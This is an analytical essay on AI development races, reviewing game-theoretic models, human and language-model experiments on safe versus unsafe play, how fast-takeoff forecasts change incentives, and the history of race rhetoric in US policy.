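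Most of these games treat the choice as a single decision, although Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries decide repeatedly. In Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model, a firm's rival responds when it speeds up, which changes the dispute about the middle range. If each firm sees the other's speed at once, the middle range is a trust problem, because neither can gain by racing while the other paces. If the lag is longer than the limit in the table above, the same firms, with the same profits and danger, face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer mutual pacing, but each would gain by secretly starting to race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had already pointed out that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, since each side can reward or punish the other's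 conduct. Below the middle range, the firms face neither game, because both prefer a mutual race.

This also helps to explain the best arguments on the other side. The forum essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, whereas building AGI is in effect already using it. Both argue that a response would come too late. If they are right, quick detection would be enough only if it revealed a secret project well before completion. If building AGI takes large data centres and many months of visible work, rivals may have time to respond.

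The answer affects what an agreement would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, states need penalties or some other change to their payoffs, because each would break a promise even if it trusted the other to keep it. In a trust problem, a state needs only enough confidence that its rival will hold back, though the level required may be high. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the values used in the table, a state would need to be 79 percent confident at *C* = 2, 31 percent at *C* = 4 and 13 percent at *C* = 6.

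Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States' decision to build superintelligence depends on how confident it is that China will not. The United States believes that building it would carry a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that holding back would carry a 20 percent chance of China building it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 percent, it would hold back, even though it feared China and the technology as much as before.

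## How people and language models behave in experimental races

In the models, developers either work out their best reply or copy whoever earns more, but real people may do neither. The closest test so far is an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). It adapts the game from *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote.

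### A race for two pounds

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Players could see both sides' last moves, progress and accumulated risk.

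The player who was ahead at the end won 100 credits, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 credit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 credits and the safe player earned 0.6.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner that made unsafe moves a third of the time under the 60 percent maximum had a 20 percent risk. The loser kept its round earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

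The table gives a player's expected credits if each side always makes the same move.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so unsafe play is not a mistake. At 60 and 90 percent, both players would do much better if both played safe. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe, and in a nine-round race that move carries a risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90. This may be one reason a high maximum risk did little to deter unsafe play.

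### What the preregistered tests found

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations, that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their unsafe moves. To measure that appetite, the researchers had participants choose one of six gambles before the race.

The data supported neither expectation. The main analysis covers 338 participants from the second round onwards. They played unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent at 90 percent risk. Given sampling error, the true difference could be up to roughly six percentage points in either direction. Participants who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

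The evolutionary model behind the game fails seriously on the first result. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, it predicts almost universal unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the data by weakening the influence of payoffs. In the best-fitting version, a player copies someone who earns 10 credits more only 52.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if payoffs had no influence.

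The researchers added the group with a 10 percent risk later, after seeing that people behaved differently from what the original model predicted. Its members played unsafe 64 percent of the time. This was significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after controlling for personal characteristics. The groups also played months apart and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The lower risk may have encouraged unsafe play, but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

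### Matching a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. These analyses were exploratory, so the patterns need to be confirmed in new data.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to play unsafe after their rival did. In the fullest model, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is 0.607 (standard error 0.192, *p* = 0.002). For a player whose own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

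Part of this association may exist because some pairs settled into unsafe play early, which would make each player's last move predict the other's next one even if neither was responding to the other. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline.

The evidence on race position, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. In the next table, a negative coefficient means that players who were further ahead played unsafe less often.

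| Model | Coefficient for each step ahead | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and last moves as separate factors | +0.106 | 0.057 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Effect of position depends on last moves | −0.238 | 0.150 | 0.113 |
| Same, with the player's first move included | −0.296 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Same as the second row, with a baseline for each pair | −0.286 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

Only one of the four specifications gives a significant negative effect, and that effect is barely significant. The last three coefficients apply only when both players had just played safe. In the model that includes the first move, being further ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play after a player's own unsafe move.

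The experiment doesn't show whether falling behind makes people reckless, because unsafe moves put a player ahead. Habitual risk-takers therefore tend to take the lead, which could hide a tendency to gamble when behind.

The experiment also cannot show whether a more winner-take-all prize makes people cut safety, because the prize and the rules of competition were the same in every group and only the risk varied. It cannot show how people treat a disaster that would harm everyone, because a setback hurt only the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han list both limitations, yet they conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice but was not tested in this experiment.

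### When the winner takes more of the prize

Economists have varied the prize in simpler contests. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), 237 people in Copenhagen competed in groups of three for a total of 360 Danish crowns, then about $61. Each player's score depended partly on luck. Players could pay to raise their average score, which counted as effort, or to make both very good and very bad scores more likely.

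Each group played under four different ways of dividing the same total, in varying order. Players could set effort and gambling each anywhere from 0 to 30.

| First, second and third prizes | Predicted gambling | Actual gambling | Predicted effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 0 | 4.8 | 18 | 17.3 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 18 | 17.1 |
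| 150, 120, 90 | 0 | 3.9 | 6 | 13.8 |

People gambled 15 to 45 percent more when the winner took everything than when the prize was divided in other ways. All three differences are statistically significant, but the difference from the 210–120–30 contest is no longer significant when only the first contest each group played is compared. The theory predicted more gambling under winner-take-all, but by a much larger margin. Effort was nearly the same in the first three contests, so giving everything to the winner encouraged gambling without making people work harder.

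People gambled less when the prizes for first, second and third place were 180–180–0 than when they were 360–0–0, although last place earned nothing in both contests. In the 180–180–0 contest, a player only had to avoid coming last, and a wider spread of random outcomes made that harder. In a race among several AI developers, the payoff for coming second may therefore matter separately from the payoff for coming last.

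These contests are the closest evidence on enmity because, with the total fixed, they varied the gap between winning and losing. But gambling for a high score differs from cutting safety, since it did not make a player faster on average and a bad result harmed nobody else.

In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) also find that people take more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants can win. Their participants became more careful with experience but still took too much risk. Schedlinsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to trial and error rather than a real understanding of the contest.

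### Risk without a reason

Competition can encourage risk even when risk does not help. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 students 100 units of play money in each of 15 rounds. The students could bet any part of this on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning, and the richest member of each group then won a cash prize. Betting nothing was always the best strategy, since the rivals' bets would probably fail.

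The average bet was 18 in groups of two and 37 in groups of four. It rose to about 50 when groups of four also learned the winner's total after each round. The larger groups had a larger prize, so the average prize per person stayed the same. An equilibrium model predicts a bet of zero in every case. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people associate success with taking risks and follow that rule of thumb where it does not apply. If developers do the same, a race could be more dangerous than their payoffs imply.

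An earlier experiment gives better evidence about the effect of falling behind. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) had 280 students choose how much to stake on a gamble over nine rounds. Some kept their own winnings, while others competed in groups of three for a single prize. Among competitors who saw everyone's results after each round, those behind staked an average of 68 out of 100, while leaders staked 47. Luck in the gamble largely determined who was ahead, so this difference is less likely to come from habitual risk-takers ending up in one position.

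Competition had mixed effects on how much students staked. When students saw results after every round, competitors staked 60 on average, compared with 49 for students who kept their own winnings. When students chose their stakes and saw results only every three rounds, competitors staked slightly less, 55 compared with 59, though the difference was not significant over the whole experiment. The study compares competition with individual pay, so it does not show what happens when an existing contest becomes more winner-take-all.

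In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) examine the size of a lead and whether luck affects both contestants alike. In their two-person contest, people mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the race game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The main comparison covers seven models, including small versions of GPT and Gemini as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each model played against a copy of itself.

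Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people averaged 56 percent. The models also responded differently to risk, as the following rates of unsafe play show. The human figures exclude the first round.

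| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. It played unsafe 33 percent of the time on average across the risk levels, which implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent risk too. At each level, it almost always chose whichever of the two fixed policies in the earlier payoff table is better for a pair, although it may have done so without calculating those payoffs.

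GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to the human one, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its own next move. In a statistical model of its choices, the rival's last move supplied 7 percent of the predictive weight, compared with 48 percent for people. People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

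A short description of the company's executive could outweigh every other factor. Changing the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe play by at least 50 percentage points in every model tested this way. The rates in the table therefore show how a model responds to one particular prompt and are poor evidence of a stable tendency toward safe or unsafe play.

### Whether the models understood the game

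Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension, but on a different model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2024. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A model can evidently repeat the rules and make valid moves without being able to work out the consequences of those moves.

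The wording of the prompt also affected play. Qwen never played unsafe when the prompt told a story about technology companies, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. In one test that replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story affected play only when P stood for safe.

The seven newer models may have been less confused than Qwen, since most are probably far more capable, but the audit did not establish that they understood the game. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory and specific to the models, prompts and settings they used.

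Their races with more players need the same caution, because the results don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and there were no matched two-player races.

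GPT-5-nano appeared to take more risks when behind in these larger races, at 33 percent for players in last place and 20 percent for leaders. With risk-seeking descriptions, the order reversed, to 50 percent for players in last place and 63 percent for leaders. Pham and colleagues suspect that reckless players had moved into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human results.

### How the predictions fare

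The experiments test some parts of the theory much better than others.

| Prediction | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| A higher private risk makes safe conduct spread | People behaved the same at 60 and 90 percent |
| Competitors answer speed with speed | Moderate support in the human race |
| Competitors who are behind gamble | Supported in a tournament, uncertain in the race |
| Higher enmity reduces safety | Indirect support from contests that divide a prize differently |
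| Raising all payoffs in proportion changes nothing | Untested |
| A more decisive contest reduces safety | Untested |
| Fear of a shared disaster encourages restraint | Untested |

People tend to match a rival, so models in which competitors respond to each other fit their behavior better than models in which each competitor chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of such a response can keep both firms at a slow pace. The threat did not reliably restrain players in the experiment, where more than half of all moves were unsafe even when mutual safety would have paid far better. Retaliation may have come too late, as it does in the short races of *To regulate or not*.

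It is hard to guess how people would treat a shared disaster. Concern for the other player might make them more careful than the models predict, or they might rely on their rival to be careful. The stakes were also very small, and participants who risk £2 in a 20-minute online task may not behave like executives or officials who fear a catastrophe.

The race game would be much closer to the 2013 model if a setback wiped out both players' earnings and the loser's prize varied between groups while the winner's stayed at 100. The model predicts safer play when the loser receives 50 instead of nothing. Another group could play for prizes of 200 and 100 instead of 100 and 50, with all round payments also doubled. If its members played no less safely, that would support the prediction that the size of the prize does not matter by itself.

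## What a belief in fast takeoff changes in the models

People who expect a fast takeoff have to decide whether to say so in public. One argument for keeping quiet has four premises:

1. Publicity leads developers or governments to expect a fast takeoff.
2. They then expect the first arrival to win more decisively and more permanently.
3. This makes them cut safety.
4. Nothing else that the belief changes makes up for the loss of safety.

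If all four are true, an accurate forecast can make the race more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) present much of this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the story of an AI race takes hold. They do not conclude that people should keep quiet about such forecasts, and their article describes both a possible intelligence explosion and the danger of losing control of it.

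Whether publicity changes anyone's expectations depends on how real audiences have reacted to warnings. The models can test the other premises.

### News about capabilities and news about stakes

The 2013 result by Armstrong and colleagues that a race is safest when teams know least is about knowledge of capabilities. In all three versions of their model, every team knows the stakes, including how much worse it is to lose than to win, so the result does not show that silence about the stakes would make a race safer.

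A forecast of fast takeoff mainly changes what teams believe about the stakes, so to model its effect we have to change the payoffs and hold the teams' knowledge of capabilities fixed. The forecast may still be harmful, but the "information hazard" result does not establish that.

When a company reports that its AI now does most of its research, it gives rivals a reason to expect a fast takeoff and also reveals its own progress. An outside forecaster's estimate of takeoff speed need not reveal anything about who is ahead.

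### A decisive prize or a likely catastrophe

Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, and μ, the width of the range of capabilities, is 0.5. At first they value winning at 100, losing safely at 80 and disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, is (win − lose)/(win − disaster), or 20/100 = 0.2. With *n* = 2 teams, the formula *s* = μ/(*en*) gives 1.25. This is above 1, so both teams take full precautions and there is no risk.

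They then come to believe a forecast of fast takeoff and conclude that winning is worth 1,000 and losing only 100. Enmity rises to 900/1,000 = 0.9, and the risk of disaster rises to 72 percent.

If the forecast also leads both teams to value a disaster at −8,000, enmity is 900/9,000 = 0.1. They return to full precautions, even though the gap between winning and losing is 45 times as large as it was at the start.

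The 2013 formulas give the same order of risks when teams know more about capabilities:

| What the teams believe | Enmity | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast (100, 80, 0) | 0.2 | 0% | 72% | 35% |
| Decisive prize (1,000, 100, 0) | 0.9 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| Decisive prize and catastrophe (1,000, 100, −8,000) | 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

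The forecast matters least when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then gamble at almost any level of enmity.

Teams have to fear disaster strongly to offset the effect of the larger prize. If they have no information about capabilities and value disaster at −1,000, as bad as victory is good, the risk of disaster is still 44 percent. It reaches zero only when they value disaster at −2,600. The teams would also take full precautions if they expected the loser to receive at least 750 of the winner's 1,000, even if they valued disaster at 0.

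The disaster must also seem much worse than defeat. If the teams value losing at −7,000 and disaster at −8,000, enmity is 0.89 and the risk is 72 percent again. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Officials who think this way may race even if they fully believe in the danger.

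*The Manhattan Trap* links the belief that a technology would be decisive to the belief that it would be dangerous. This gives forecasters a good reason to present the two beliefs together, but an audience may not accept both.

### Whether speed implies a decisive and lasting victory

A developer can expect a fast takeoff without expecting to suffer much from losing. In the example, the team with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest lead decides the contest before the forecast is made. The teams still take full precautions because they hardly mind losing. A forecast that only made small leads seem more important would therefore not make teams like these less careful.

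A rapid advance also doesn't have to bring permanent defeat for everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI. They also cite writers who think espionage would soon erase any lead. A government that accepted these arguments could expect a fast takeoff and still expect to remain an independent power.

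Faster progress could also raise or lower the benefit of cutting corners, depending on whether it mainly magnifies the effect of time lost to testing or widens the capability gaps between developers.

The premise that victory would be decisive and lasting is therefore plausible for governments that already fear conquest, but weaker for companies that expect to keep selling products after a rival gets ahead. Where the belief makes losing much worse, the 2013 model supports the conclusion that developers cut safety, unless they already take no precautions or the increase in what they stand to lose is too small to matter.

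### Danger that precautions can and cannot prevent

Teams that expect a fast takeoff may think a disaster is both more likely and more damaging. Whether this makes them more careful depends on whether they think their precautions would help.

Suppose the teams come to believe that even a fully cautious winner has a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that the chance of safety at every other level of precaution falls in proportion. In the 2013 model, their behaviour does not change. The extra wins a team could gain by cutting safety are worth 10 percent less, but so is the safety it would give up in the races it would have won anyway. With the decisive prize and disaster valued at 0, the teams still choose a safety level of 0.28, and the total risk of disaster rises from 72 to 75 percent.

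Suppose instead that full precaution still prevents disaster, but each precaution a team skips adds twice as much danger as before. A team that cuts safety is then more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and the same calculation gives a risk of 44 percent rather than 72 percent.

A warning that a fast takeoff will probably end badly whatever anyone does may not restrain any developer, but each developer has a reason to take particular precautions if warned that the takeoff will end badly without those precautions.

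### Less time for safety work and less time to respond

In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster beyond the safety limit is below 0.5, firms can only race. If it is above 1, they can only pace, and between those values they can do either.

If a fast takeoff doubles the firms' top speed but leaves safety research unchanged, racing takes a firm three times as far beyond the limit in the same period. The profits it would give up by pacing also triple, so the cutoffs rise to 1.5 and 3. At a disaster rate of 0.9, where pacing used to be possible, firms can now only race. The disaster rate would also have to triple to restore the original balance.

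If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the cutoffs rise only to 1 and 2, and the danger would have to double to offset this. A forecast that AI will automate safety work along with capability work therefore weakens restraint less than a forecast that capabilities will outpace safety. But even equal acceleration makes pacing harder unless the firms also expect more danger.

Faster progress also makes secrecy more valuable. If the firms' top speed doubles but the speed of safety research does not, a firm that secretly races for a month gains three times the lead over a rival that is still pacing. The same delay in detection therefore does more harm.

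A belief in fast takeoff could also be dangerous without changing anyone's safety level. Rendall and colleagues discuss preventive war, in which a state attacks before its rival gets too strong. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed country over work that still seemed harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The 2013 model cannot represent this danger because its teams can choose only their own precautions.

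### When the takeoff itself is shorter

Gan varies the length of the takeoff directly, but treats it as a fact that every laboratory knows rather than a belief. The table's first column shows how long the takeoff would last if each laboratory put half of its computing power into capability research. The racing laboratories choose their own research share.

| Takeoff at half of computing power | Research share when racing | Actual length of takeoff | Racing risk | Risk under a common rule |
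|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

The size of the prize and the value of a month's head start are the same in every row, so the laboratories' harder racing in a short takeoff does not come from a belief that the prize has become more decisive or more final.

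This is because Gan packs the same total hazard into fewer months when takeoff is faster, so the added exposure from delay cancels more of what a laboratory gains by learning about safety. At a research share of one half, an extra month of learning avoids about 11 percentage points of hazard in both the 9-month and 18-month takeoffs. The added exposure cancels 6.4 of those points in the 9-month takeoff but only 2.6 in the 18-month one.

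This supports the argument for silence, because it is another way that speed makes matters worse. But the risk rises only modestly, from 66 percent for a 36-month takeoff to 77 percent for a 9-month one, partly because Gan sets the danger at half of computing power to 75 percent whatever the takeoff's length. Laboratories that also expected a short takeoff to be more dangerous overall would have more to gain from delay.

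Beliefs about the productivity of safety research also matter, but both lower and higher estimates can push laboratories toward capability research. When Gan assumes that each month of safety work is a quarter less productive, the laboratories put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research because waiting no longer helps much, and the risk rises from 75 to 89 percent. When safety work is assumed to be twice as productive, they also put 95 percent into capability research because there is less danger left to avoid, but the risk falls to 44 percent.

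### When AGI seems closer

Abraham and colleagues model beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive, rather than how fast AI will improve afterwards. The two can differ, since a government might expect a long wait followed by a sudden takeoff. But a government that expects AI to automate AI research soon may expect both a shorter wait and a larger prize.

In the repeated version of their model, AGI fails to arrive in a round with probability *p*, and both countries then collect returns from ordinary progress. If each has to choose either the cautious or the faster pace and stick to it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

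(1 − *p*)(*G* − *c*) < *p*(*C* − *F*).

*G* is what a country gains by accelerating alone and so improving its chance of being first, and *c* is the shared harm from risky AGI. *C* is a country's return per round from ordinary progress when both countries are cautious, and *F* is its return when it accelerates alone.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their formula supports this if racing for AGI is tempting but caution has the higher payoff until AGI arrives. It can also give the opposite result, as in this invented example. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, so *G* is 12.

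| Shared cost of risky AGI | Return per round from caution, compared with accelerating alone | Mutual caution is stable if the expected wait for AGI is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 higher | more than 4.5 rounds |
| 20 | 2 lower | less than 5 rounds |

In the first row, developers are cautious because of ordinary progress, so a forecast that AGI is near makes them less cautious. In the second, they are cautious because they fear what a rushed AGI would do, while ordinary progress gives them a reason to hurry. The same forecast then makes them more cautious because the danger seems closer than the profits.

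The second row may describe the AI industry better, since companies that release stronger models sooner can win customers. But it applies only if governments think the danger from rushing outweighs the advantage of being first, and forecasts of a decisive prize may undermine that belief. If the sign of the effect is uncertain even in a model this small, there is little basis for a general rule that shorter timelines make cooperation harder.

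### Rivals who believe different things

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the benefits and risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* says that states act on their perceptions rather than reality, but it too uses one value for the cost of disaster and leaves differing beliefs to later work. Its formulas can still show what happens if two equally capable states disagree and each knows what the other believes.

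In the next table, *W* is again the winner's advantage, *C* is the cost of disaster, and σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is 0.1.

| One state believes | The other believes | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 0.5, *C* = 1 | *W* = 0.5, *C* = 1 | Both pause or both race |
| *W* = 0.5, *C* = 1 | *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | Both race |
| *W* = 1, *C* = 4 | *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | Both race |
| *W* = 1, *C* = 4 | *W* = 1, *C* = 4 | Both pause or both race |
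| *W* = 1, *C* = 10 | *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | The more fearful state pauses and the other races |

With these numbers, both states race if even one is convinced that victory will be total, because the other does not want to be the only one that pauses. The belief that disaster would be four times as bad as victory is good stops the race only if both states hold it. A state pauses alone only if its fear of disaster is extreme, and its pause lowers the risk only from 15 to 12 percent.

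This imbalance is perhaps the best theoretical reason to worry about publicizing forecasts. One government may read a balanced forecast as news about power while another reads it as news about danger, and the first government can determine the outcome for both.

### A rival's AI as the only danger

Fear of disaster can also make the race worse if each side thinks that only the other's AI would be unsafe. In the example with payoffs of 1,000, 100 and −8,000, suppose a team is certain that its own AI will be safe whatever precautions it takes, but gives its rival's AI a 10 percent chance of disaster. A rival's victory is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 8,000, or −710, to the team. The gap between winning and losing is 1,710, compared with 910 if disaster were worth 0. Since the team also sees no drawback to cutting safety, it takes no precautions.

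Tan calls the extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium" and connects it to the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom's term for the tendency of a group's most confident member to act when the others would hold back. Tan's example is Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI to counter what he saw as other companies' misaligned systems.

A team that thinks its AI is safer because it tests more carefully has to keep testing for that belief to remain true, while a team that trusts its own skill or good intentions has no such reason to keep testing. Tan's model does not distinguish between these two sources of confidence, because it treats each side's beliefs about safety as given.

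Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead of China, made a more careful case for going first. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. The 2013 model partly supports this. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so at an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.3 allows three times as much precaution as a lead of 0.1. But the lead in that model comes from greater capability, and a country that got ahead by skipping precautions would not gain this extra room for safety. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would choose to use its lead for safety, or that China would wait for it to reach superintelligence.

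### Beliefs that become common knowledge

Unlike a private briefing, a public forecast lets everyone see that everyone else has heard it. Game theorists call something common knowledge if all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end.

Suppose advisers privately persuade two governments to raise their estimates of *C* from 1 to 4, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Each government would now like to pause if the other did. But each thinks its rival still puts *C* at 1 and will race, so both race. Telling one government that the other has changed its mind may not help. If it thinks its rival hasn't heard about its own change of mind, it will expect the rival to race out of mistrust.

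A warning that both governments accept in public removes these doubts about what the other believes. A mutual pause is then possible, although each government must still be at least 31 percent confident in the other. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks, ways to make it common knowledge, and ways to verify that both countries keep their commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which recognising a shared danger helped rivals restrain themselves.

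Silence would prevent this kind of agreement, which is a reason against keeping quiet. But publicizing a forecast of a decisive prize can do similar harm, even if nobody believes it. Suppose two governments put *W* at 0.5 and *C* at 1 and would both pause if they trusted each other. In this model, each needs to be about 48 percent confident that its rival will pause before it will pause too. If a widely reported forecast makes each suspect that the other now expects a total victory, their confidence may fall below that level, and both would then race even though neither expects a total victory.

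## What public warnings have done so far

The argument for silence depends on the premise that publicity changes what developers and governments expect. This premise is hard to test because public talk about AI mixes several messages. A speaker may predict that AI will advance suddenly, claim that another country is racing to build it first, or warn that it could escape human control. The argument for silence concerns predictions of sudden advances, but most of the evidence that talk has encouraged racing comes from claims that a rival is racing.

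### Race talk in Washington

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual one. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further and called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that a race needs two competitors trying to win, but that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race is mostly between American companies.

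Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the race narrative to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese firms get ahead.

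Forecasts of a fast takeoff became influential later. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, key members of the Biden administration grew concerned that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. This is good evidence that a government can act on such beliefs, but weaker evidence that publicity led to them. The administration had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Transformer attributes that policy partly to officials who had worked on AI at universities and research centres, so appointments may have spread the ideas as much as publications did.

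Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the best-known public forecast of a takeoff race, did not appear until 2024. He argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Later that year, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but the commission did not necessarily get the idea from him, because Altman had made the Manhattan Project comparison to officials seven years earlier.

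Much of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget and that Chinese spies would target AI companies. This doesn't show that his essay caused these events. It may have encouraged some of the spending, and he started a fund that invests in chips and energy, but AI companies also needed computers to serve paying customers.

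*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI drive competition and justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Supporters do defend such projects by citing the need to stay competitive, but we don't know how much less they would have spent without that argument.

### Founders who acted on warnings

Warnings about AI have also led some people to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

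Anthropic's founders also acted out of concern about AI's risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he expected a careful company to reduce the danger from the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's approach leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices.

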